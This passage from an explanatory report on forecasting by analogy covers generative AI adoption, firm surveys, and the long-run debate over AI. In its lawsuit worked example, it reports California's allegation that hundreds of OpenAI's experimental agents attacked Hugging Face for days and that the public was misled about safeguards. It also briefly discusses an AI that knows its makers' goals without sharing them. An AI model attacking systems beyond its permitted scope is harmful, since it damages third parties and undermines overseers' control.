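Their test checked whether outcomes fell in each part of the range as often as they should. For example, 10% of firms should grow more slowly than the slowest tenth of their comparison class. For one-year forecasts with the best trait, the observed shares differed from the expected ones by only 0.17 percentage points on average. But a class of randomly chosen firms would also pass, as long as growth in general hadn't changed, and it wouldn't help predict which firms would grow faster. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using industry than for using operating margin. Firms whose margins had risen more also tended to grow faster, which is some separate evidence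 for using the margin. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) extends the method to several traits at once.

Lovallo and colleagues' film study is more favourable to choosing analogies by similarity. Their method, which combined a comparison class with similarity to the target, forecast revenue better than regression did. Overall, studies conflict on whether choosing by similarity helps. It seems to help when the forecaster already has good evidence about which traits drive the outcome.

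How closely the target resembles past cases also matters. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* summarises an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that the experiments favouring the outside view used new cases very similar to the old ones. One year's Christmas shopping resembles the previous year's much more than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. When no past case is close, two people can choose different reference classes and have no way to settle which is right.

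### A process that has not changed

Averaging removes the quirks of individual analogues, because some are too high and others too low. It doesn't remove an error that they all share. If b is the shared error and s is the typical distance of a single analogue from the analogues' own average, then, leaving aside the target's own luck,

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

for n independent analogues. Only the second part shrinks as n grows.

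Suppose a new product will take 10 years to reach half of households. If earlier products also took 10 years on average, and typically differed from that average by 6 years, there is no shared error. If they took 16 years on average because products used to spread more slowly, with the same scatter, the shared error is 6 years.

| Analogues averaged | Typical error, none shared | Typical error, 6 years shared |
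|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 20 | 1.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 100 | 0.6 years | 6.0 years |

In the second case, using 100 analogues instead of five hardly helps. It also makes the forecaster overconfident, because the scatter of 100 cases suggests that their average is accurate to within about half a year.

The electronics products had a shared error of this kind, since newer ones spread faster than older ones. Shared errors can also come from how the analogues are chosen. If every analogue is a product that succeeded, their average will be too optimistic however many there are. If one expert recalls all the cases from one industry, the cases may share that industry's peculiarities, which is a good reason to recruit experts from different fields.

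Old cases can also help. Theising and colleagues state that their method assumes a process that works similarly over time. When they tested it with cases from the past five, 10 or 30 years, the best results all came from 30 years. Firms' growth rates were apparently stable enough that the benefit of extra cases outweighed the harm from any change. Forecasters can check for change by sorting the analogues by date and looking for a trend, but this won't reveal a change that begins with the target case.

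This condition is well supported, because the arithmetic holds for any subject and the electronics test shows how large the shared error can be. Nobody has compared the accuracy of old and recent analogues for conflicts, so we don't know how much the condition matters there.

### Unaided judgment that is little better than chance

Analogies should help most where unaided judgment is poor, because a method can remove only the errors people would otherwise make. Green and Armstrong's averages fit this, since their unaided experts were barely better than chance and analogies helped noticeably.

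The individual conflicts don't show the same pattern. In the five where unaided judgment was within seven points of chance, analogies raised accuracy by an average of 15 points. In the two where unaided judgment was well above chance, analogies raised accuracy by 42 points in Water Dispute and lowered it by 16 in Nurses Dispute, an average gain of 13. In Telco Takeover, where none of the unaided forecasts was right, analogies raised accuracy by only eight points. Some conflicts may be hard to forecast with or without analogies.

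Comparisons between groups of forecasters give more support to the idea that analogies help less expert forecasters more. In the study of the two digital policies, analogies improved the forecasts of less expert people but made those of more expert people less accurate. Forecasts based on past products were only slightly better than Dell's own, and McIntyre and colleagues' system did about as well as an expert buyer.

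Theising and colleagues' example of Amazon shows that a well-informed forecaster can be right to depart from the comparison class. In 2018, 43 analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by between 14% and 23% over the next year. Between 77% and 88% of the firms in its comparison class had grown more slowly than that. They reasonably advised the analysts to re-examine their optimism, but Amazon's sales then grew by about 20%. One company proves little, especially one chosen for its fame, but the analysts evidently knew something about Amazon that could not be seen from its margins.

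The evidence for this condition is weak. The forecaster's knowledge of the target seems to be what matters, and a low score on earlier questions is only a rough sign of that knowledge.

### A checklist for a new question

The forecaster should write down an unaided forecast before looking for analogues, so that they can later score both it and the forecast based on analogies. The first three questions matter most for forecasts of quantities, because neither a rule nor a well-informed expert can make up for unsuitable cases.

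| Question | Support for the condition | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the process still work as it did when the analogues occurred? | Strong | Adjust for any trend across the analogues, or use another method |
| Are there at least five analogues, including failures? | Strong for quantities, weak for lists of outcomes | Move a quantity forecast back towards the average of a wider class |
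| Do they match the target on traits known to affect the outcome? | Conflicting | Use the plain average of a wider class |
| Can their outcomes go on the same scale as the target's? | Weak | Convert them to shares, ratios or ranges |
| Does someone know the closest cases at first hand? | Weak | Check the facts in written records |
| Did the forecaster choose a rule before seeing the analogues? | Conflicting | Choose one, and record the expert's own forecast beside it |
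| Would people otherwise be forecasting with little knowledge of the target? | Weak | Expect a small gain, and use the analogues mainly to question confident forecasts |

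## Can the spread of AI products be forecast from earlier technologies?

Forecasts based on earlier technologies would have badly underestimated how many people took up generative AI at first, but they become reasonable guides once surveys have measured the first two years. A forecaster who used the internet's values of p and q in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have predicted that 17% of working-age Americans would be using generative AI in the third quarter of 2024. The survey figure was 45%.

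The spread of AI products is the AI question closest to the product launches on which researchers have tested forecasting by analogy. Many earlier technologies have adoption records, and several organisations now measure AI use every few months. But these organisations don't all measure the same thing, and whether a forecast counts as accurate can depend on which measure is used.

### What counts as use

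The best data for comparing technologies come from an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming wrote its questions for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), closely following the wording of a government survey that had asked about computers since 1984. Their later quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, shows that the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the same survey, gives a figure of 60.8% for August 2026.

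Use at work fell more sharply that summer, from 45.2% of employed people in the second quarter (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*) to the tracker's 40.5% for August. The share of working hours spent using AI also fell, from 6.3% in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*) to 5.3%. With around 4,500 respondents per survey, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of nearly five points in use at work. One low reading doesn't establish a decline, but the Bass model can't represent one, because it counts everyone who has adopted, and that number never falls. The survey counts people who use AI now.

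Other surveys measure AI use differently. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a technology trade association's figures for people who have ever used generative AI. *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (PPC Land, 2026) covers a poll about use in the past week, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) covers a Gallup study of employees.

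| Measure, United States | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 75% | Wham |
| Adults who used an AI platform in the past week | 65% | PPC Land |
| People aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 61% | Harvard University |
| Workers who use it for their job | 41% | Harvard University |
| Adults who use it every day | 30% | Wham |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
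| Working hours spent using it | 5% | Harvard University |

*All figures are from May to November 2026.*

A forecast of 60% for 2026 would therefore be too low, about right or twelve times too high, depending on the measure. The polls also give conflicting results. The weekly figure of 65% comes from May, when Bick and his co-authors found that only 62% used generative AI at all. The poll behind the weekly figure had about 1,000 respondents, and its result three months earlier was 52%.

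Adoption speed also depends on the population studied. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 80% of students at one selective American college took up generative AI in under two years, whereas computers took more than 20 years to reach that level in the survey data of Bick and colleagues.

### A forecast from computers and the internet

The survey of 18- to 64-year-olds allows a simple test, because Bick and colleagues plotted adoption of all three technologies from the release of the first mass-market product. For computers, they chose the IBM PC in 1981 as the starting point, and adoption rose from 20% in year 3 to 70% in year 22. For the internet, they started from 1995, when the US government opened its network to commercial traffic. Internet use rose from 20% in year 2 to 60% in year 7, and then slowly to 90%.

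To borrow p and q, a forecaster first needs m. Take 90% of people, the level that the internet eventually reached. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year t, the Bass curve can be rearranged as

F/(1 − F) = p(e^((p+q)t) − 1)/(p + q).

The left side is the ratio of people who have adopted to people who will adopt later. For the internet it was 20/70, or 0.29, in year 2 and 60/30, or 2, in year 7. The only values that fit both ratios are p = 0.112 and q = 0.125. The forecaster then puts those values and the 90% into the curve for generative AI, starting in November 2022.

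The table repeats this for computers and for the average household product, which has a p of 0.03 and a q of 0.38. It also shows the results if the forecaster instead dates computers from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, and the internet from 1991, when the World Wide Web became public.

| Analogue | p | q | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet from 1995 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 17% | 27% | 36% |
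| Internet from 1991 | 0.013 | 0.357 | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Computers from 1981 | 0.084 | 0 | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Computers from 1977 | 0.028 | 0.072 | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Average product | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6% | 12% | 19% |
| *Survey result* | | | *45%* | *55%* | *61%* |

*Share of Americans aged 18–64 using generative AI in the third quarter of each year. For computers from 1981, no positive q fits the record, so q is zero and p matches the year-3 figure.*

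Every forecast is far too low, even the best by 25 to 28 points each year. Averaging them wouldn't help because they share this error, as the forecasts in the electronics test did, though the error here is much larger.

Price is a likely cause. Early PCs were expensive, and going online took a modem and a subscription, whereas anyone with a phone or a computer could try ChatGPT for free. The difference between use at work and at home supports this explanation. Bick and colleagues (2024) found that 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's release, close to the 25% who used computers at work three years after the IBM PC. Outside work, where people had to buy their own computers, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers.

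Adoption of generative AI at work later outpaced that of the PC. By the fourth quarter of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The working paper's abstract described adoption at work as being as fast as that of the PC, while the abstract of the version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in 2026 describes it as faster.

It would be fairer to compare AI products with free services that people reached through devices they already had, such as web search and social networks, but most published comparisons use things people had to buy. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* calculates that AI spread about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones. These comparisons describe how fast AI has spread but are poor evidence about how fast the next free service will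 spread.

*Generative AI adoption climbed faster than smartphones, tablets* (Lebow, 2023) forecast that 77.8 million Americans would use generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The accompanying chart, reproduced in *Building Trust* (2024), counts people of any age who use a technology at least once a month. Of the roughly 200 million Americans aged 18 to 64, the first published estimates for late 2024 imply that about 65 million had used generative AI in the previous week, and the revised estimates imply that about 93 million used it at all. Teenagers and pensioners would add to these totals, so the forecast was probably somewhat low, but it was much closer than the analogues. The forecasters had seen ChatGPT's first months of use, which were not available to anyone borrowing parameters before its launch.

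### The starting date

The choice of starting date matters more here than the choice of technology. Moving the internet's start from 1995 back to 1991 cuts the forecast for 2026 from 36% to 8%. The earlier start adds four years of slow growth, so the fitted curve has a much lower p and a much higher q.

Either 1991 or 1995 can be justified as the starting date. Measuring from 1995 leaves out the slow early years, when millions of people were already online, but measuring from 1991 compares a system then used mainly by researchers with a finished consumer product. Bick and colleagues, who chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT, acknowledge the problem for computers, noting that starting in 1977 would imply slower adoption than starting in 1981.

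The start date for generative AI is also ambiguous. OpenAI opened an earlier model, GPT-3, to outside developers in June 2020. If the forecaster counts from then and keeps 1995 for the internet, the forecasts for the three years become 40%, 48% and 55%, all within about seven points of the survey results. Someone who already knows the results could present this as a success for the internet analogy. But a forecaster in 2022 would have had no good reason to pair those dates, since GPT-3 in 2020 was closer to the early Web than to the internet of 1995.

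The chart with smartphones has this problem too. It dates smartphones from the iPhone's release in June 2007, but the smartphone sales data in the electronics test begin in 2003.

### After the first survey

Starting from a measurement removes most of the difficulty. The forecaster finds when the earlier technology reached 45% and uses its level two years later as the forecast. For the third quarter of 2026, the internet gives a forecast of 59% if dated from 1995 and 61% if dated from 1991. The survey result was 61%. Computers give 50% or 52%, and the average product gives 63%. Changing the internet's starting date now moves the forecast by about two points, compared with 28 before.

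This agrees with Wright and Stern's results for foods and medicines. But the analogues had little advantage over a simpler method, as in MacRae's test on declining technologies. Extending a straight line through the first two quarterly surveys gives a forecast of 58%.

The calculation also uses an estimate for the third quarter of 2024, 44.6%, that was not available at the time. The estimate available that autumn was 39.4%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Starting from 39.4% lowers each forecast by four or five percentage points, to between 45% and 59%.

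### The size of the market

Changing m, the share of people who eventually adopt, would not have corrected the original forecasts. With the internet's p and q (dated from 1995), the forecast for 2026 is only 40% even if everyone eventually uses generative AI, and 28% if m is 70%. Starting from the 2024 survey instead raises the forecast to 61% with an m of 100% and 53% with an m of 70%. The difference between the two is modest after two years but eventually grows to 30 points.

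The surveys so far are not enough to settle the value of m, the share of people who eventually adopt. If adoption is dated from ChatGPT's release, no Bass curve with an m of 90% fits the surveys. Even a curve with no imitation, set to match 2024, reaches 70% by 2026, above the actual 61%. An m of 65% does fit, with a p of 0.59 and a q of 0.24, and would mean that adoption is almost complete. But if adoption is dated from June 2020, an m of 90% also fits, with a p of 0.12 and a q of 0.17. The 65% estimate may also be too low, because short records tend to lead to underestimates of m.

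The market size, m, may not be fixed for AI products. The Bass model assumes that a product stays much the same while people decide whether to adopt it. Generative AI in 2022 was mostly a chatbot that answered questions, whereas current products also carry out long tasks. Someone who had no use for the chatbot may want a product that can do those tasks, so each major improvement can enlarge the market.

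The term "generative AI" covers many products. Bick and colleagues gave their survey respondents ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. In late 2024, 28% of respondents used ChatGPT, 17% used Gemini, and 14% used AI built into other software, such as Microsoft's Copilot. The survey would miss people who use a built-in feature without recognising it as generative AI.

Individual products can follow quite different curves from the whole category, so a forecast could be right about AI as a whole and wrong about which supplier would lead. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes payments to AI companies by businesses that use Ramp, a corporate spending service. The share paying OpenAI rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off. The share paying Anthropic accelerated in early 2026 and overtook the share paying OpenAI.

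### Autonomous vehicles

Li, Garces and Daim (2019), in *Technology Forecasting by Analogy-based on Social Network Analysis*, tried to make the choice of analogue less subjective. They compared three candidate technologies as analogues for autonomous vehicles. They treated each technology's patents as a network and chose the best candidate using the average number of links per patent (average degree) and the share of all possible links that existed (density).

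The abstract gives neither an adoption level nor a date, so it contains no forecast that can be checked against today's driverless taxis. There is also reason to doubt its use of patent networks to choose a comparable technology. Patent networks show how inventions build on one another, but adoption depends on other things, such as price, safety rules and whether people trust the vehicle. Two technologies with very similar patents could therefore spread at quite different speeds. In the electronics test, even choosing by traits much closer to the buyer's decision hardly improved on choosing a product at random.

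Driverless taxis also show that the relevant measure of adoption can change after a forecast is made. A sales curve for autonomous vehicles counts buyers, but a taxi passenger doesn't buy a vehicle. Passengers can only use the service where a company operates it and regulators allow it, so early growth depends heavily on permits and fleet size. Availability mattered similarly in Wright and Stern's comparison of test cities with national launches. A forecast that could be scored would name a city or country, a date and a measure, such as the share of taxi rides without a driver.

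### Will businesses take longer?

The argument that businesses will adopt AI slowly draws on the history of electricity and computers. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which took decades. On this view, a firm may buy AI quickly but will need years to reorganise its work around it.

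Those who expect faster adoption reply that AI needs no new buildings and little new equipment. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through its API moves to the newest model within two months. This is good evidence that existing customers can upgrade quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly other firms become customers.

The longest official record of AI use by firms is the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which runs every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the data from before and after this change would mistake the effect of the new question for a surge in adoption.

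In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, after an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", with the old name added in brackets (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The change made little difference to reported AI use in healthcare, which Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists as 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%.

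Other surveys of firms find much higher numbers. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September 2026, although Ramp's customers may not be typical and its index doesn't count free tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI. Part of the gap comes from firm size. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the 18% of firms that used AI in the Census data for the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the ranking of countries can depend on who is surveyed, with the United States ahead of Europe in surveys of workers but behind it in surveys of firms.

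Adoption by firms is growing fast. The Census figure rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the 11 months before the latest rewording. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's running average rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

The evidence on how much those firms do with AI, however, supports the slow view. Of the firms that had adopted AI by last winter, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow, because fewer than half of the workers in most occupations use it.

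Both sides can therefore be right about different outcomes. AI has reached workers faster than computers did, but most firms report little change so far. The history of electricity is a better analogue for the limited change in firms than for the speed of adoption. But it is only one case, and the firms' executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

For the near future, firms' own plans may be more useful for forecasting AI use than any earlier technology. In the winter survey, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and actual use averaged 21.1% across the six surveys from mid-May to late July. Firms later underestimated their use slightly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months, in surveys that ended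 in early May, and that the share using it had reached 25% by November.

The Census series can also be used to test longer forecasts. If use keeps rising in a straight line at the pace of the 11 months before the rewording, half of American firms will be using AI in late 2029. If it follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, it will reach half of firms around the end of 2028. A curve that levels off at 60% reaches half at the end of 2029, so even three more years of data might not be enough to distinguish it from steady growth.

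## Can disputes over AI and its long-run course be forecast from precedents?

Precedents can give a reasonable starting forecast for some disputes over AI, but they are weak evidence about when AI will outperform people at most work. A lawsuit, for example, has named parties and can end in only a few ways, and lawyers who worked on similar cases know how those turned out. The long-run question has only a handful of precedents, and machines did not become better than people at most jobs in any of them.

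### A lawsuit as a worked example

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the platform for more than two days in July. California alleges that this was one of at least 80 incidents, that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

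The structured-analogies method starts with an unbiased description of the dispute, which for California's suit against OpenAI would have to draw on both sides. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The complaint, quoted in Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

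The administrator also lists the possible outcomes, which might be:

- A: California loses or drops the case, and OpenAI owes nothing.
- B: The parties settle, and OpenAI pays California less than $100 million.
- C: The parties settle, and OpenAI pays California $100 million or more.
- D: California wins at trial, and the judgment survives any appeal.
- E: The case is still open at the end of 2029.

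The list needs a deadline because such cases are slow. The states that sued Meta over harm to children in 2023 did not settle until August 2026.

California's suit against Meta is an obvious analogue. The state sued under the same Unfair Competition Law, alleging that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked and had lied about the risks. Meta settled in the second week of the trial, just after the head of Instagram began testifying (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts California's share at $1.5 billion or more. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' time on its apps and to accept an independent auditor, all subject to a judge's approval.

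The next steps are to recruit experts and have them list analogues and rate each one's similarity. No experts took part in this example, so the ratings in the table are invented. One column is for a rater who looks mainly at the parties, and the other is for a rater who looks mainly at the legal claim.

| States' earlier suits | How they ended | Closest outcome | Rating by parties | Rating by legal claim |
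|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies | 1998 settlement with 46 states, about $206 billion over 25 years | C | 3 | 3 |
| Opioid distributors and Johnson & Johnson | 2022 settlement, up to $26 billion | C | 3 | 4 |
| Johnson & Johnson, Oklahoma only | State won $465 million in 2019, but its supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021 | A | 4 | 7 |
| Juul (vaping) | 2023 settlement with California, five other states and Washington, DC, $462 million | C | 5 | 4 |
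| Meta | 2026 proposed settlement, up to $17 billion | C | 8 | 5 |

Green and Armstrong's fixed rule forecasts the outcome of the highest-rated analogue. The rater who looks at the parties rates the Meta case highest, because the same attorney general is again suing a large technology company and wants it to change its practices as well as pay, so the forecast is C. The forecast is A if the rater looks at the legal claim and rates Oklahoma's case highest. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled that public nuisance law did not cover making and selling a legal medicine, and a California court might decide that it does not cover testing software.

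The two raters use the same five precedents and agree on how each one ended. They disagree only about which similarity matters, and that alone changes the forecast from a large settlement to a win for OpenAI. The forecast also depends on the rule used. Counting the analogues, or adding up their ratings, gives C in both columns because four of the five cases ended in large settlements.

Someone who knows California law well might add the public nuisance suit that cities and counties there won against makers of lead paint. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If the second rater gave that case an 8, the forecast would change back to C.

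The size of a payment is harder to predict from the Meta case than whether OpenAI will settle. Meta faced dozens of states and claims about harm to millions of children, whereas California is suing OpenAI on its own, mostly over damage and danger to computer systems. An expert could reasonably match the Meta case to B instead of C.

The precedent also shows that the outcome list doesn't account for conditional payments. Meta will pay $12 billion in any case and another $5 billion only if rivals agree to similar terms, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). OpenAI might seek a similar deal, since it complains that California has singled it out and offers to help develop standards for the whole industry. The administrator should therefore decide in advance whether conditional payments count towards the $100 million.

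Some related cases don't belong in the table. Florida's suit against OpenAI, covered in the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, is very similar to California's but has no reported outcome. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) covers a school district's settlement with Meta and a Los Angeles jury's award of $6 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and Google. Lawyers use such early results to estimate what the remaining claims are worth, so these cases may have influenced the states' settlement, and counting them separately would give the same events extra weight.

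The five cases in the table aren't fully independent either, and they are the ones people remember. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* compares the Meta deal with the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, and both come to mind largely because they were big. State suits that ended quietly are easy to forget. A list of every case California's attorney general has brought under the Unfair Competition Law would probably include more small settlements, which would give B a better chance.

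If structured analogies worked as well here as in the eight conflicts, the forecast would still be wrong more than half the time. Role-play, with law students playing the two sides, might be more accurate, as it was in those conflicts. But the case is a good test of both methods because nobody knows the outcome yet, so hindsight can't affect the description of the case, the list of outcomes or the choice of analogues.

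### How many precedents does the long run have?

Forecasters use at least four analogues for AI's long-run course, each for a different question.

| Analogue | Typical question | Comparable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | How long will firms take to benefit? | Three, with steam and computing |
| Industrial Revolution | What will happen to workers? | The same three |
| Nuclear weapons | Can governments restrain a dangerous technology? | One technology, in about ten countries |
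| Evolution of human intelligence | How much computing does human-level AI need, and will it share its makers' goals? | One |

In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) classes steam, electricity and information technology as general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and raise productivity throughout the economy. He thinks AI may be the next one, and that its full effect will take time.

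Even if AI does belong in this group, three precedents leave a wide range of possibilities. If the four technologies are like random draws from the same population, each is equally likely to be the fastest, so AI has a 25% chance of being faster than all three precedents and a 25% chance of being slower than all of them. With 19 precedents, each chance would be only 5%. The three precedents are also connected, because power stations used steam to generate electricity and computers run on electricity.

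These cases are also hard to turn into a date. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* cites Paul David's finding that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo, an invention of the 1870s. Counting half a century from the release of ChatGPT gives the early 2070s, but counting from the first AI programs of the 1950s gives the 2000s, when most firms had hardly used AI. Neither date is a forecast of when AI will outperform people at most work, because electricity never did so.

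A forecast of AI's effect on workers depends on how much of the precedent the forecaster uses. Early textile machinery increased the demand for weavers and raised their wages (IMF, 2025). Power looms then took over the weaving, and hand-loom weavers barely survived as their wages collapsed. A forecaster who used only the first stage would expect AI to raise the pay of people who work alongside it, while one who used both would expect the gain to be temporary.

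Nuclear weapons provide more cases for narrower questions. To forecast whether a government will accept limits on AI, a forecaster could look at each country that built a bomb, gave one up or signed a treaty. The countries influenced one another, but there are many decisions to compare, and some of the treaty negotiators are still alive. Whether the world as a whole will avoid disaster has only one precedent, the period since 1945. Only people who survived that period or were born later can study it, so a good outcome so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

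A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes how the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the evolution of human intelligence as an analogy for AI. Evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, but most people don't try to have as many as possible. Similarly, an AI system might know what its makers want without wanting it too. The analogy explains how this could happen, but a single case that nobody witnessed can't show how likely it is. Developers can also examine a model and retrain it before release, which has no equivalent in natural selection.

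### Does the evidence for precedents carry over to AI?

In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. He said the outside view needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one bag. He also thought that people usually pick an analogy after deciding what result they want. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not mention this data requirement.

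Yudkowsky's requirement is too strict for forecasting in general. ShapeFinder produced useful forecasts from wars with very different causes, but its developers had enough cases to check that close matches beat random ones. Three technologies are too few for that check. Hanson may be right that a forecaster doesn't need identical cases, but forecasting from similar ones requires some evidence that they turn out similarly.

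People now use "outside view" for extending a trend, deferring to experts or doubting a claim because it sounds strange, as well as for forecasting from comparison classes. This makes the evidence on comparison classes seem to cover more than it does. Some of the other methods may be good ways to forecast AI, but studies of comparison classes don't show that they are. Forecasters can test whether a set of precedents is a comparison class for AI by checking whether AI differs from them more than they differ from one another. If it does, the precedents provide only an analogy. Steam, electricity and computing are probably only analogies for machines that can do most human work.

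Forecasters' earlier claims can also serve as precedents. Some people have argued that AI reached roughly the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing. Nick Bostrom, however, had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s in a 1998 paper, and Hans Moravec made a similar judgement in his book *Mind Children*. If capable people had made this comparison decades earlier, it was a poor basis for a confident forecast. Comparing these claims is a more sensible use of precedent than comparing AI with electricity, because the earlier claims closely resemble the later one. But it only weakens one argument for human-level AI arriving early, and doesn't supply a better date.

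### The case for expecting slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case for reasoning from earlier technologies. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that this would still hold if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system.

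This argument rests on both the number of precedents and the claim that the cause of slow change in those cases is also at work now. A forecaster can check that claim against current evidence, and the finding that most firms use AI but report little effect on productivity fits it well.

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world without being able to predict electricity or computers. This caution is reasonable given how few precedents there are, but it makes their view harder to score as a forecast. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves self-improvement.

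In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario of very rapid progress *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that their examples of slow adoption, such as hospital software for detecting sepsis, involve an older kind of AI that institutions had to buy and install, whereas anyone can start using a chatbot on their own. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be correct, since clinical decisions cover much more than diagnosis.

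The two sides also draw different lessons from driving. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand their tests. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in months, and concludes that the delay came from how much data AI systems need, which could fall. The precedents don't show whether self-driving cars or teenage drivers are the better comparison.

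The more important disagreement is about who has to adopt AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the speed at which ordinary firms change hardly matters at first, because AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research. These companies face little regulation and know how to use the technology. The electrification of factories is a poor precedent, because dynamos weren't used to design better dynamos. Computing is a closer one, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers. That feedback produced decades of fast but fairly steady progress, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. But people still did most of the thinking, and the dispute is about what happens when AI does most of it instead.

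Other critics make a similar point. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't put AI in the same class as past technologies. The post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that even the Industrial Revolution may be too weak a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced that too.

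A fixed rule can only yield outcomes that the precedents contain. In all of the general-purpose technologies used as precedents, people found other work that machines couldn't do, so a forecaster following the rule would predict that they will do so again, however capable AI becomes. That may turn out to be right, but the forecaster would have assumed it by choosing those cases.

In the abstract of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), a joint statement from the two camps, Kapoor and colleagues describe AI as mostly a normal, tool-like technology until strong artificial general intelligence emerges, if it does. They also expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Both camps therefore accept earlier technologies as a guide for some period. They disagree about whether that period will end soon, which can't be determined from those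 technologies.

### A forecast based on brains and evolution

No scored test seems to have compared analogy-based forecasts of AI's long-run course with other kinds of forecasts. The closest thing is a check on the assumptions behind *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how it worked.

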